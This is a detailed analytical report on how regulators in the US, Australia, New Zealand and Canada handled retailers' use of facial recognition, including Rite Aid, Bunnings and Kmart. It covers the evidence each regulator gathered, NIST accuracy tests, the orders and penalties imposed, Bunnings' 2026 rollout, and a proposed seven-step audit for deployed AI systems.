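This is a fair description of the case, because Rite Aid could have kept the system and still deleted the Bronx picture. But it leaves open whether a carefully run system would pass, because the FTC's complaint doesn't specify how low the rate of false matches would have to be.

### Rite Aid's answer

Rite Aid rejected the allegations about facial recognition. It described the system as a pilot in "a limited number of stores" and said it had stopped using it more than three years earlier, before the FTC began investigating. Its statement did not address the false matches or the incidents.

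Rite Aid's description of the program as a "pilot" is hard to reconcile with the FTC's complaint, which alleged that the company expanded the technology after a pilot in a few stores and used it for at least seven years. "Limited" is fairer, since most of its stores did not have it. Rite Aid's claim that it stopped before the FTC got involved may well be true, and is compatible with the FTC's allegation that the company stopped only after learning that press coverage was imminent. Reuters published its investigation in July 2020.

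Rite Aid had filed for bankruptcy two months before it agreed to settle, and it had reasons to end the dispute quickly even if that meant accepting a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance. Its agreement therefore isn't good evidence that it expected to lose. The FTC described the settlement as its first enforcement action over alleged discrimination by automated decision-making, according to Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology*. No judge decided whether harm from false matches meets the unfairness test, so another retailer could still argue that it doesn't.

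### What tests show, and why laboratory accuracy did not settle the case

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, tests facial recognition software from suppliers around the world. In December 2019, while Rite Aid's system was still running, NIST published a study of how errors differ between demographic groups, using 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The differences depended on the algorithm, and some very accurate products for searching a database showed no detectable difference in false matches, according to a copy of the study's summary on Explore AI Ethics (2019). The summary also stresses that a system's owner needs to know its own algorithm. Rite Aid could have learned from the study that it needed to ask whether its software was biased, although the study could not have answered that question.

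NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes more recent tests, in which NIST searches for people's faces in a database of about 350,000 other people and counts how often an algorithm reports a false match. It uses country of birth as a rough proxy for ethnicity. In one example, the false match rate for East Asian women was about 200 times that for Eastern European women. In another, the rate for West African women was 19 times as high, and in a third the gap was at most threefold.

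The composition of the database affects these figures. It contains 94,115 East Asian women but only 27,994 Eastern European women, so the software has about 3.4 times as many chances to confuse an East Asian woman with someone in her own group. If nearly all false matches happen within groups, the remaining gap, about 60-fold, comes from the algorithm. The same adjustment widens the gap for West African women from 19-fold to about 50-fold, because the database contains only 10,675 of them. NIST warns that its figures don't carry over to other databases for this reason. The same effect could have been serious at Rite Aid, since most of the stores with the system were in non-White neighbourhoods.

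Better photographs don't necessarily close the gaps in false match rates between groups. False matches happen mainly because faces are physically similar, and they occur even with pristine images, according to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*. One cause of the gaps is training data with too few people from a group, which can lead the software to give higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers from that group. Because the shop applies one threshold to everyone, more of those strangers are then wrongly matched. Sharper pictures would probably have greatly reduced Rite Aid's errors but left some of the difference between groups.

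The best products keep improving. In August 2026 the supplier IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had ranked first in NIST's tests of searches through 12 million police mugshots and in the top tier for fairness in false matches. But the Federation of American Scientists concluded in 2026 that greater accuracy had not eliminated bias. It added that bias may be larger outside controlled settings and is harder to measure there. Shops could help measure it by recording errors by demographic group, which Foodstuffs did not do.

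An excellent result on a NIST test would not have answered the FTC's complaint against Rite Aid. NIST uses photographs from visa offices and border crossings, where people stand still and face the camera. Rite Aid compared people walking through a shop with blurry pictures that its own employees called inadequate. According to the law firm Wiley's *FTC Issues Policy Statement on Biometric Information, Signaling a New Enforcement Priority*, the FTC said in its 2023 policy statement that it would judge test results by how closely the test resembled real use.

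A retailer may also be running an older version of the software than the one that tested well. In slides with results up to 2026, NIST's Patrick Grother shows broad gains in accuracy but lists the use of old algorithms as a risk. A shop that installed its software in 2018 and never updated it doesn't benefit from its supplier's 2026 score.

Much of the alleged harm also came from decisions that software tests don't cover. Rite Aid chose which neighbourhoods to use the system in, shared watchlist entries between distant stores, kept entries that had repeatedly produced false matches, and let untrained staff decide how to respond to alerts. A much more accurate algorithm would have flagged fewer innocent customers, but employees could still have thrown out those it did flag without checking who they were.

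## What evidence regulators asked for, and how they got it

The FTC could describe what happened in Rite Aid's pharmacies because it had the company's alert records, an internal presentation and a supplier contract. Australia's Privacy Commissioner had less evidence about Kmart, which had no written comparison of scanning with other methods and could not say how many people it had put on its watchlist. What regulators could establish depended largely on how early they learned of a system and what the retailer had written down.

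### How the investigations began

In 2022 the consumer group Choice looked into facial recognition at 25 of Australia's largest retailers, and its findings led the OAIC to open cases against Bunnings and Kmart that July. The OAIC also investigated the appliance chain The Good Guys but later dropped the case, according to iTnews' *Bunnings breached Australian privacy laws with facial recognition tech*.

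Choice's work came late. Bunnings had stopped using its system in November 2021, more than seven months before the OAIC opened its investigation. Kmart was still scanning shoppers in 28 stores when its case opened on 11 July 2022, and it switched the system off four days later.

Outsiders had little chance of finding out sooner. Kmart's privacy policy first mentioned "images from facial recognition software" in November 2021, 17 months after the system began operating. Bunnings' policies never mentioned the technology while it was in use. A regulator that waits for consumer groups or journalists to report a problem therefore relies on companies being open about their systems, and a lack of openness was one of the things these companies did wrong.

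Reuters sent journalists into 75 Rite Aid stores to look for facial recognition cameras, and its July 2020 article probably prompted the FTC's investigation. British Columbia's regulator asked the province's largest retailers whether they used the technology. Quebec's didn't have to ask, because the law required Metro to notify it. New Zealand's regulator commented on Foodstuffs' plans before the trial began.

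| Case | How the regulator learned of it | First use | Investigation opened | First ruling | First use to first ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rite Aid | Probably press reporting | 2012 | After July 2020, by the company's account | December 2023 | About 11 years |
| Bunnings | Consumer group | November 2018 | July 2022 | October 2024 | Almost 6 years |
| Kmart | Consumer group | June 2020 | July 2022 | August 2025 | 5 years 2 months |
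| Canadian Tire stores | Regulator's own questions | 2018 | 2021 | April 2023 | About 5 years |
| Foodstuffs trial | Company consulted it beforehand | February 2024 | April 2024 | June 2025 | 16 months |
| Metro | Compulsory notice | None | By October 2024 | February 2025 | Ruling came before use |

The Foodstuffs figure makes New Zealand look slightly better than it should, because the company had used facial recognition in some stores since at least 2018. Bunnings and Kmart have also waited longer than the table suggests, because the Tribunal took another 15 months to decide Bunnings' case and won't hear Kmart's until early 2027.

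### Powers to demand answers

The Commissioner can compel a company to answer questions and produce documents after she opens an investigation on her own initiative under section 40(2) of Australia's Privacy Act. She does not have to hold a hearing if she can decide the matter adequately without one, and Kind decided Kmart's case entirely from written material.

The FTC can issue a civil investigative demand, which is similar to a subpoena, to require documents, written answers and testimony. Its complaint against Rite Aid doesn't describe the demands it made, but it cites an internal presentation and a contract clause in which a supplier refused to guarantee accuracy, and companies rarely volunteer such documents. New Zealand's Commissioner can also require information, but he had less need to do so because Foodstuffs had agreed to collect data for its trial.

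### Kmart's file

Kind's footnotes to the Kmart determination show how an investigation by written notice works. She labels the documents from Kmart with an R and those from the software supplier with a T, and gives dates for most of them.

Kmart sent its first answers in early August 2022, about four weeks after the case opened. It attached a list of the stores, two versions of the staff guide, photographs of its signs, three privacy policies, the Wesfarmers minimum standards and a sample training completion form. The supplier explained in a letter on 3 October how the software turned a face into numbers. Four days later Kmart answered a second round of questions and added five compliance checklists and its records of prevented refunds.

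Kind cites nothing further from Kmart until April 2025, after she had sent the company her preliminary view. She may have held documents she didn't cite, and the OAIC was also working on the Bunnings case. But the OAIC seems to have had most of its Kmart evidence within three months and then taken nearly three more years to decide, so collecting evidence was probably not the main cause of the delay.

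The delay did affect the last piece of evidence. In April 2025 the only witness, the manager who had sponsored the project, made a written statement about what she had believed in 2020. Kind accepted that the manager's belief was genuine. Nobody questioned the manager at a hearing about whether learning the regulator's objections had changed her memory.

The checklists were better evidence because Kmart had filled them in at the time. In September 2021 it marked itself as non-compliant with the Wesfarmers standards on notice because the test stores had no signs about facial recognition. It also had no process for handling customers' requests or complaints about the system until about March 2022. These admissions helped Kind show that Kmart knew about the problem.

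#### Records Kmart did not have

Kmart said it could not say how many people it had listed over the two years because of the "dynamic nature of enrolments". It could count only the people on the list the day the system stopped. A log of every addition and removal would have supplied the total, and without one, nobody can work out how many people Kmart listed by mistake. Kmart also said that, to the best of its knowledge, it had never listed a child. This is hard to check, because an employee at a returns counter can only guess a teenager's age.

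Kind noted that the watchlist total was missing but drew no conclusion from it. Kmart had no count of the people it had scanned, so she estimated one. It also couldn't say when each store had put up its new sign, only that it had told stores to do so on 7 October 2021. Five stores were already scanning people before that month, and Kind inferred that they had probably had no sign at the time. She cited the checklist and the instruction to staff not to tell customers about the technology.

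Kmart's lack of a written comparison between facial recognition and other methods hurt its case most, because Kind gave it as one of her reasons for finding the company's belief unreasonable.

### What each regulator obtained

The table compares the evidence in the four main cases. The Bunnings column combines the Commissioner's investigation with the Tribunal's review.

| Evidence | Bunnings | Kmart | Foodstuffs | Rite Aid |
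|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and incident records | Obtained, with many examples of violence and theft | Obtained, but most figures redacted | Obtained, with an outside evaluation | Alert records obtained; no estimate of theft prevented |
| Alternatives considered | No formal assessment from 2018; testimony in 2025 | No written comparison | No test against extra guards | Not an issue in the complaint |
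| Watchlist rules | Obtained | Obtained; size redacted and total listed unknown | Obtained; practice differed from the written rules | Obtained; staff often ignored the picture standards |
| Accuracy | Evidence of human checks; no published error rate | No test cited | Alerts and confirmed matches published; none by ethnicity | Company had no tests; FTC inferred errors from alerts |
| Deletion | Average time published | Automatic deletion described; periods redacted | Share deleted within a minute published | Pictures generally kept indefinitely |
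| Training | Six staff trained | Guides and an example sign-off form | Trained checkers, but some alerts had incomplete notes | One or two hours required, rarely checked |
| Supplier's answers | Hitachi's matching process described at the hearing | Letter from the supplier | Account of the data used to train the software | Contract and correspondence |
| Testimony | Staff and security experts, at a hearing | One written statement | Interviews with store staff; regulator visited ten stores | Complaints from customers; no trial |

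The regulator saw the redacted figures, but readers and other retailers cannot. In the two Australian cases, even the regulator lacked information about accuracy. Kind cited no test of Kmart's software, though a redacted passage might mention one.

Witnesses appeared in person only in the Bunnings case. The five-day hearing in October 2025 revealed that Hitachi supplied the system, according to Biometric Update's *Hitachi revealed as Bunnings' facial recognition supplier at OAIC appeal hearing*. Bunnings' barrister, Ruth Higgins, told the Tribunal that no human took part in Hitachi's five-step matching process. A former Bunnings security chief testified the next day that staff had double-checked alerts before approaching anyone. Both statements can be true, because staff checked the alerts after the software had finished matching.

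A hearing also lets each side challenge the other's figures. Bunnings claimed that thefts had increased, and the regulator's lawyers replied that the number of incidents per store had fallen. When a chain opens new stores, total thefts can rise while thefts per store fall, so the total alone would exaggerate how much worse things had become for staff. After hearing this objection, the Tribunal still found that Bunnings had a very serious problem.

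Testimony at the hearing also had to make up for the lack of documents about why Bunnings had chosen facial recognition. *FRT was logical choice for gang-targeted retailer, Bunnings witness tells Australian court* (Panichi, 2025) reports that a security expert gave evidence about the cost of repeat thieves' crimes in 2018. Summarising Bunnings' case, its lawyer, Higgins, said that the company had tried the technology only after its other alert systems proved "unsatisfactory and ineffective", according to ChannelNews' *Bunnings Faces Privacy Showdown Over Use Of Facial Recognition*. The Tribunal accepted much of the evidence behind her summary, but a 2018 report comparing the systems would have been easier to test.

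### Who has to prove what

Australian law requires consent unless an exception applies, so in practice the company has to show that it qualifies for one. Kind wrote that she was "not satisfied" that Kmart met the conditions, and she did not have to prove that scanning was unnecessary. The GDPR puts the burden on companies more explicitly, as Article 5(2) requires them to be able to demonstrate that they comply.

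In Australia, the company only has to show a reasonable belief. Squire Patton Boggs argue that Kind treated this standard as a demand for proof in the Bunnings case. She was more careful with Kmart, but she still expected evidence that somebody had thought about the system's limits and the alternatives.

In the Rite Aid case, by contrast, the FTC would have had to prove at trial that the company's practices had injured customers or were likely to. This can help a company that keeps no records, because the agency may be unable to count the victims. The FTC got around this by using the time and place of alerts to find matches that could not be right. It also made the missing records part of its accusation.

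The Australian cases give retailers mixed incentives about keeping records. Some of the strongest evidence against Kmart came from its own checklists and guides, which might lead a cynical company to write less down. But Kmart's lack of written records on alternatives to facial recognition also counted against it. Bunnings overcame a similar gap, but only with extensive evidence at a hearing.

### The assessment Bunnings never wrote

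The Tribunal held that Bunnings should have carried out a "formal, structured and documented" risk assessment from the start. Bunnings had pointed to its legal advice, staff training and quick deletion of data, and told the Commissioner that it had considered privacy from the beginning, according to Clifford Chance's *Facing a reckoning* (2024). But it developed its minimum standards only later, according to *Bunnings faces off against the Privacy Commissioner over facial recognition technology* (Schulz and Metzeling, 2026). The Commissioner argued that Bunnings' governance records were incomplete and that it had produced no evidence of the reviews its own rules required, according to King & Wood Mallesons. The Tribunal found that Bunnings' steps "amounted to random enquiries and actions", as quoted in National Law Review's *Mixed Blessings* (2026).

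That seems harsh on the deletion feature, which later helped Bunnings win on consent, but a set of precautions reflects only the risks that somebody thought of. A formal assessment would have had to go through each privacy principle, including the one on telling customers. Anyone who did that in 2018 should have noticed that a sign about "video surveillance" did not mention facial recognition.

The failure did not make the scanning itself unlawful, because APP 1.2 and the consent rule in APP 3.3 impose different duties. APP 1.2 requires a company to take reasonable steps to set up practices, procedures and systems that ensure it complies with the Act. Neither of the exceptions to APP 3.3 that Bunnings relied on lists a written assessment as a condition. The Tribunal could therefore find that Bunnings had breached APP 1.2 and still decide, from other evidence, that its belief had been reasonable.

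Australian law doesn't expressly require private companies to write a privacy impact assessment. Commonwealth agencies must write one for high-risk projects, as Holding Redlich point out. A government review of the Privacy Act proposed extending the duty to other organisations, but Pinsent Masons note that the first round of reforms left the proposal out. The Tribunal in effect imposed a similar duty on Bunnings by deciding that an assessment was a reasonable step, given how sensitive the information was. The GDPR makes the duty explicit, and Spain's regulator fined Aena for that breach alone.

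Kind had treated the missing assessment differently in the Kmart case, where she considered it in deciding whether the company's belief was reasonable. Schulz and Metzeling likewise warn that a company can break the law if it checks too little to form a reasonable belief, even if the scanning later turns out to have been necessary. Bunnings' win shows that this checking need not be set out in a single document, but not that a company can skip it, because the Tribunal had evidence that Bunnings had tried other measures and considered the privacy risks.

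Squire Patton Boggs call the findings on notice and governance important but the easiest to fix. That is true for a new system, because a company can write an assessment before it switches the cameras on, but Bunnings could not go back and write one for 2018. Holding Redlich's *Learnings from the Bunnings FRT appeal* (2026) suggests obtaining expert opinions as part of the assessment. A company that did this would have, from the start, the kind of evidence that Bunnings had to gather for a hearing seven years later. The OAIC now tells retailers that they need a detailed risk assessment specific to their own circumstances before they deploy the technology.

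### No regulator tested the software

None of the regulators in the four main cases seems to have run its own test of a facial recognition system. The FTC reanalysed Rite Aid's alerts, and New Zealand's Commissioner sent staff to stores and used figures from an evaluator that Foodstuffs had paid. Australia's Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, relied on written answers from Kmart and its supplier. Law firms' accounts of the Bunnings case mention expert evidence but no test by the OAIC.

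When Canadian privacy commissioners investigated the facial recognition software in Cadillac Fairview's digital mall maps, they found five million stored face templates by copying data themselves. They were checking what the system had kept, not how often it was wrong, but the discovery shows how much a regulator can miss if it only asks questions.

Regulators often couldn't test the systems because retailers had switched them off before the regulator arrived or soon afterwards. Testing also wasn't always necessary. Whether Kmart collected sensitive information doesn't depend on how well its software recognised people. The FTC accused Rite Aid of failing to check its system's accuracy, which the FTC could prove without measuring that accuracy.

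A test would have mattered more in the Bunnings case. Kind and the Tribunal disagreed about the risk from false matches, but neither published an error rate for the software or the people checking its matches.

A regulator could measure missed matches fairly easily while a system is running, by adding volunteers to the watchlist and having them walk into the store 200 times. If the software recognised them 180 times, the true detection rate would probably be between 86% and 94%, assuming the visits were independent. False matches are too rare for this method. At Foodstuffs the software produced an unconfirmed alert about once in 423,000 scans, and a tester would need nearly 1.3 million scans without a false match to be 95% confident that a system's rate was no higher than that. Only the store's own cameras scan that many faces, so the regulator would have to rely on the retailer's record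 of which alerts staff had confirmed.

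## What the orders required and what retailers did next

Rite Aid, Bunnings and Kmart had all stopped scanning shoppers' faces before regulators told them to. The orders could therefore affect only the data the companies still held and what they would have to do before scanning anyone again.

| | Rite Aid (2024) | Bunnings (2024) | Kmart (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on scanning | Five years, then strict conditions | No time limit | No time limit |
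| Stored data | Delete within 45 days | Keep for a year, then destroy | Keep for a year, then destroy |
| Models built on the data | Delete | No requirement | No requirement |
| Telling the public | Notices under any later system | Published statement | Published statement with an apology |
| Testing before any return | Required | No requirement | No requirement |
| Fine | None | None | None |
| Position in December 2026 | Stores closed | Consent finding overturned, other findings upheld | Under review by the Tribunal |

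### Rite Aid: deleting the pictures and the models

The FTC's *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation* contains the most detailed terms any regulator has written for facial recognition in shops. The FTC issued it on 5 March 2024, after the court approved the settlement, to replace Rite Aid's 2010 data security order. The agency had also accused the company of violating the 2010 order, partly because it assessed many suppliers' security orally and kept no records.

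The ban covers every Rite Aid shop, pharmacy and website until about March 2029. It applies to any software that uses faces to produce a match or alert for security purposes, even if a person helps, such as by checking each alert. Ordinary cameras are exempt, and so is facial recognition of staff, or of patients receiving medical care, if they expressly consent.

Rite Aid had 45 days to delete its customers' pictures and "any data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part therefrom", and to confirm the deletion under penalty of perjury. This term clearly covers biometric templates, and it would also cover a matching model trained on the pictures, even if they made up a small part of the training data. Without it, a company could delete the photographs and keep much of what it had gained from them. Removing the influence of particular pictures from a trained model is hard, so the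 owner would usually have to retrain it or go back to an earlier version.

The deletion requirement is weaker against suppliers. Rite Aid had 60 days to identify the third parties that had received pictures or models, send them the complaint, tell them to delete what they had received and demand written confirmation. It had to pass their replies to the FTC, but it could not force them to comply. The requirement also excludes government bodies, so a police force that had received a customer's picture could keep it.

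### Rite Aid: conditions for using the technology again

After the ban, Rite Aid could have scanned customers only under a written monitoring programme. It would have had to assess the risks before switching a system on and at least once a year afterwards, and give the results to its board. Most of the assessment's requirements correspond to specific allegations in the complaint. The company would have had to consider what staff might do after a wrong alert, which groups lived near the chosen stores, whose faces were used to train the software, and whether customers could avoid the system without losing access to the shop.

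Each year it also had to test the system on consenting people, in conditions close to those in its stores, and check whether error rates differed by race, sex, age or disability. These tests are much better evidence than a laboratory score, but false matches are so rare that a test on volunteers would probably produce too few to show differences between groups.

Requiring staff to record whether each alert was right, and what they did about it, would probably have revealed more. Rite Aid had to review the watchlist at least monthly and remove any picture linked to two or more wrong alerts. That review would have caught the Bronx picture that kept setting off alerts in Los Angeles, because employees had marked some of those alerts as bad matches. The rule is crude, since it would also remove a picture with fifty correct alerts and two wrong ones. But its crudeness makes it easier to enforce,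 and the company could replace the picture with a better one of the same person.

The order also told Rite Aid not to use a system without reliable scientific evidence that its results were "likely to be accurate", but it set no minimum accuracy rate. Its definition of inaccurate results includes missed matches, which suggests that a scan with no alert counts as a result. On that reading almost any system would pass, because nearly every scan is of an unlisted person whom the software correctly ignores. If only alerts count, a system could fail because it deters listed people so well that most of the remaining alerts are false. A second condition partly makes up for the lack of a minimum rate by requiring Rite Aid to stop using a system if it had reason to believe that wrong alerts could cause substantial harm and it could not promptly fix the problem.

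Rite Aid would have had to write to people it put on the watchlist, explain why, say how long they would stay on it, and give them a copy of their picture if they asked. When staff acted on an alert in a way that could harm a customer, the company would have had to tell the customer when and where the alert occurred and how it had led to the action. The customer could then complain and get a written answer within 37 days. These notices would have helped the shoppers whom Rite Aid's staff wrongly searched or ejected. But the company could withhold them because of safety concerns or the nature of a security incident, and a shop could cite those reasons for much of its watchlist.

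The FTC required independent assessments of Rite Aid's information security, but the company itself would have tested its facial recognition.

### The order outlived the shops

Rite Aid filed for bankruptcy in October 2023, so the settlement needed the bankruptcy court's approval. The company left bankruptcy in 2024, filed again in May 2025 and closed its last stores that October. If the deadlines ran from 5 March 2024, Rite Aid had to delete its own data by 19 April 2024 and contact third parties by 4 May 2024, about a year before the second filing.

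The order's conditions for resuming facial recognition never took effect, because Rite Aid's stores closed with more than three years left on the ban. The order also names the company's successors and assigns, but a rival that bought a closed pharmacy's prescription files would probably not count as one. So nobody knows whether a retailer could run facial recognition in its stores under these conditions, or would find them too expensive.

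### What was left of the Australian orders

In 2024, Kind ordered Bunnings not to use the system again, to publish a statement about the breach, and to destroy the data after 12 months, according to MinterEllison. The statement had to explain how Bunnings had used the technology and how customers could complain, CPO Magazine reports. Kmart received much the same orders in 2025, but its statement had to include an apology.

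The one-year wait probably exists so that people who think a shop wrongly listed or ejected them can still ask for their data and use it in a complaint. The FTC, by contrast, could have the pictures deleted quickly because it had been investigating for years and already had the alert records it needed. Quick deletion left customers who might have wanted to bring their own claims worse off.

In Australia there was little data to destroy, because both companies' systems had already deleted the faces that matched nobody. The remaining data would have mainly concerned people on the watchlists and people the software had matched to them. The destruction orders therefore did nothing for ordinary shoppers, who were most of the people whose treatment Kind had objected to.

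The Tribunal overturned the finding that Bunnings had needed consent, which was the main reason for stopping the company from scanning customers at all. It upheld the findings of breaches over notice, the privacy policy and governance, as the National Law Review explains. In effect, Bunnings can now scan customers if it still qualifies for an exception, properly notifies them and assesses the risks first. On its website, Bunnings describes the three breaches as "areas where we could improve".

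### Fines, and the 2024 change to Australian penalties

None of the three companies paid a fine, though Spain's regulator had fined Mercadona €2.52 million over a much smaller project. The FTC could have sought money from Rite Aid over its alleged breach of the 2010 order, but the company was bankrupt, and a fine would have competed with its creditors' claims.

Australia's Privacy Commissioner cannot fine a company in a determination. She has to ask a federal court for a civil penalty. While Bunnings and Kmart were scanning, the court could impose one only for serious or repeated breaches, and the maximum was a little over A$2 million per contravention. In December 2022 Parliament raised the maximum for serious breaches to the greatest of A$50 million, three times the benefit the company gained, or, if a court cannot work out the benefit, 30% of the company's turnover during the breach.

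Since December 2024, the Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024 has allowed courts to fine a company up to about A$3.3 million for an interference with privacy that is not serious. The Act also created smaller penalties for specific failings, such as an incomplete privacy policy, and the Commissioner can issue infringement notices for these without going to court.

The middle penalty level matters most for shops. A court might not call a vague sign or a missing assessment "serious", and under the old law that could have left the Commissioner with no penalty to seek. But A$3.3 million is less than a third of the A$10 million or more that Bunnings says it spends on security each year. A large chain could treat a single penalty of that size as a routine expense, although a court can find more than one contravention. The first civil penalty under the Act came only in October 2025, when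 the Federal Court ordered the pathology company Australian Clinical Labs to pay A$5.8 million over a data breach.

The new penalties don't reach back to 2018, but they will apply to Bunnings' next system in Australia.

### Bunnings returns, starting in New Zealand

Bunnings continued to pursue facial recognition after losing in 2024. A spokesperson said then that it would put the technology in all its stores if its appeal succeeded, according to MinterEllison. In March 2026, a month after the Tribunal's decision, Bunnings (2026) announced a rollout in New Zealand, saying it had carefully considered the privacy commissioner's findings on the Foodstuffs trial. Two Hamilton stores started using the technology in April. Bunnings added 32 more stores on the North Island in May, and the South Island stores were using it by 7 July.

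Bunnings' *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) shows how much the company had changed since its first system.

| | Australia, 2018–2021 | New Zealand, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stores | 62, chosen as high-risk | All |
| Signs | "Video surveillance", later "may include facial recognition" | Signs in English and te reo Māori that state the use and purpose |
| Written risk assessment | None | Published |
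| Deletion of unmatched faces | About 4 milliseconds | Within 10 seconds |
| Checks on an alert | A small loss-prevention team | Two reviewers and a store leader |
| Theft that puts someone on the list | Serious theft or refund fraud | Goods worth NZ$2,000 or more in total |

Bunnings fixed the signs and wrote the assessment, as the Tribunal had said it should. It also narrowed the watchlist. People now stay on the list for up to 6 months for high-value theft, 12 for violence or harassment and 24 for incidents involving weapons. The system still scans everyone, though, and in every New Zealand store, not only high-risk ones. It can also hold unmatched faces for ten seconds, over 2,000 times longer than the Australian system. That is still short, but the Tribunal had relied on the Australian system holding faces only momentarily.

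The assessment is weakest on evidence. It relies on Foodstuffs' estimate of a 16% reduction in harm and argues that the two companies' stores are comparable because both have frontline workers and let in the public, which is true of almost every shop. The comparison is also hard to reconcile with the Australian case, which Bunnings won partly because the Tribunal thought its stores were very different from most others. If so, a supermarket trial is a poor guide to how well the system will work at Bunnings.

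As evidence of accuracy, Bunnings cites a NIST evaluation through a June 2022 page on its supplier's website, and notes that its software is a newer version of the one Foodstuffs tried. Under its order, Rite Aid would have had to test facial recognition software in conditions like those in its stores before using it. Bunnings started with two stores, which may have served a similar purpose, but it published no error rates from them.

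The company's recorded "threatening events" in New Zealand rose from 303 in the 2022 financial year to 697 in 2025. The assessment presents this as a 130% rise in serious harm, but the category also includes intoxication and erratic behaviour. Physical assaults made up 32 of the 2025 events, less than 5%. Repeat offenders were responsible for 34% of the events, or about 237, so a system that stopped every one of their incidents would still have left two-thirds.

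Once the rollout was complete, Bunnings (2026) reported that 69% of staff thought facial recognition had improved safety and 87% were positive about it. The research agency it hired surveyed 150 employees in May, when most of the North Island stores had only just started using the technology. With a sample that size, the 69% could be off by about seven points either way. The result matters, since feeling safe at work is a benefit in itself, but it doesn't show that assaults fell.

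Someone who suspects she is on the New Zealand watchlist can ask, and can appeal if she is. But the assessment includes no commitment to tell people when they are added, which the FTC would have required of Rite Aid. Bunnings also reviews the list quarterly rather than monthly, and sets no fixed number of false alerts after which it must delete a picture.

### Australian stores from February 2027

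Bunnings announced on 1 December 2026 that it would bring facial recognition back to Australia, starting in South Australia in February 2027. Victoria will follow from the middle of the year, and the other states and territories after that, according to Information Age. The company says it will delete unmatched faces within two seconds and use the system only to improve safety and reduce crime. Alerts will go to its loss-prevention team and store leaders, who will decide how to respond.

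Bunnings' main argument is that it recorded 8,066 threatening, aggressive or violent events in its Australian stores in the 2025–26 financial year. The Nightly's *Bunnings to install facial recognition tech in NZ stores* gives the number of stores as 450, which works out to about 18 events per store a year, or one every three weeks. At the Box Hill store, whose manager gave evidence in the Tribunal case, staff faced threatening or abusive behaviour every two to three days.

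The Tribunal decided that Bunnings could reasonably believe scanning was necessary in 62 stores it had picked as high-risk. A quiet country store sells the same axes and has the same wide entrances, but it may have very little repeat offending. If Bunnings relies on a network-wide average, it will be using violence elsewhere to justify scanning in quiet stores. A store-by-store comparison would be the obvious way to provide the specific risk assessment that the OAIC expects.

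Bunnings says it is completing a privacy impact assessment before it switches the system on, which is an improvement on 2018. But an assessment is supposed to help a company decide whether to go ahead, and Bunnings has already announced the launch dates.

The OAIC said it had played no role in "endorsing or approving Bunnings' plans", although the company had told it about them. It also warned other retailers to treat the Tribunal's decision as a case study, not as permission to use the technology. The regulator has no power to approve such systems in advance, so its statement mainly prevents Bunnings from claiming regulatory approval, as Facewatch did in Britain.

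Critics' best objection is that most violent or aggressive incidents would happen anyway, because repeat offenders were responsible for 28% of them between July 2021 and June 2026, by the company's own count. The technology law expert Rita Matulionyte made this point in an AAP report carried by the Kyabram Free Press. That share of last year's total is about 2,260 incidents. If the system instead cut all incidents by 16%, as Foodstuffs' evaluators estimated for serious harm, it would prevent about 1,290, or around three per store. The Commissioner and the Tribunal disagreed on whether that justifies scanning millions of people. Lauren Perry of the University of Technology Sydney agrees with the Commissioner and calls the scanning disproportionate.

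Other objections are less convincing. John Pane of Electronic Frontiers Australia says that cameras help investigate crime, not prevent it, and that facial recognition is effectively the same as the cameras Bunnings already has. But ordinary cameras can't warn staff that a banned person has just come in, and the Foodstuffs trial suggests that such warnings prevent some harm. Tom Sulston of Digital Rights Watch fears that Bunnings could use the technology to time employees' toilet breaks. The company rules out any use beyond safety and crime, but it could change that policy, and the OAIC would then have to discover the new use.

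The staggered dates give Bunnings a chance to produce better evidence than it had in 2018. For several months, South Australian stores will have the system and Victorian stores will not. If Bunnings published incident counts for both states, before and after February, outsiders could estimate the system's effect as Foodstuffs' evaluators did. Bunnings also plans to install entry and exit gates at 70 sites in the same financial year, so it would need to exclude those stores from the comparison or account for the gates.

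### Coles, Woolworths and the retailers that are waiting

Australia's two biggest supermarket chains, Coles and Woolworths, confirmed in August 2026 that they had tested facial recognition. Coles says it ran a small proof of concept outside its stores, without customer or staff data. Woolworths tested the technology at its support office in New Zealand. Neither has announced plans to scan shoppers in Australia. Hawkesbury Gazette's *Is your supermarket scanning your face?* (2026) opens by describing tests "in selected stores", but the companies' accounts later in the article don't support that.

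It is difficult to tell how much of this caution comes from the rulings, because public attention has probably also played a part. CHOICE's *Bunnings breached Privacy Act with facial recognition use* reports that the share of consumers who knew about facial recognition in stores rose from 24% to 53% in less than a year. A supermarket that started scanning now could no longer expect it to go unnoticed, as Bunnings and Kmart once could.

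Five days after the Tribunal's decision, Klimt, Brown and Suzuki (2026) of Clayton Utz wrote in *Bunnings "wins" appeal on Facial Recognition Technology* that they expected it to influence businesses considering the technology. So far Bunnings is the only large Australian retailer to have acted on it publicly. The supermarkets have a good reason to wait for Kmart's hearing in early 2027. Their shops are more like Kmart's than a hardware warehouse, and the Tribunal will have to decide how much a retailer can rely on financial losses to justify the technology when it can show less violence.

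## Whether the rulings give a template for auditing deployed AI

Retailers don't have to wait for Kmart's hearing to work out most of what a regulator would check. No regulator has set out the checks as one procedure, but retailers can draw them from the rulings and put them in a sensible order. A retailer needs to say what its system is for before it can show that the system works, and comparing it with extra guards only makes sense if the system works. The same audit might also suit software that doesn't use facial recognition, such as a program that ranks job applicants.

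### An audit in seven steps

| Step | Evidence needed | What would fail | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the purpose and the harm | Incident records from before the launch, and a statement of the result the company wants | A purpose that only the software could achieve | Kmart |
| Show that the system reduces the harm | Incident counts from similar sites with and without it | Anecdotes, or figures only from sites chosen for being bad | Foodstuffs |
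| Show why milder measures fall short | A comparison written before the launch | A claim that nothing else would do, with no record of what the company tried | Kmart, Canadian Tire |
| Measure errors and who bears them | The outcome of every alert, broken down by group | The supplier's laboratory score alone | Rite Aid, Foodstuffs |
| Check what staff do with the output | Records of each action after an alert, and complaints | Untrained staff, or action on alerts nobody has confirmed | Rite Aid, Foodstuffs |
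| Check notice, retention, suppliers and records | Signs, deletion logs, contracts and an inspection of what the supplier holds | Vague signs, or stored data the company didn't know about | Bunnings, 7-Eleven, Cadillac Fairview |
| Repeat at intervals and for each site | Yearly results, and reasons for treating sites as alike | One approval for a whole chain, or for ever | Rite Aid's order, Foodstuffs, Metro |

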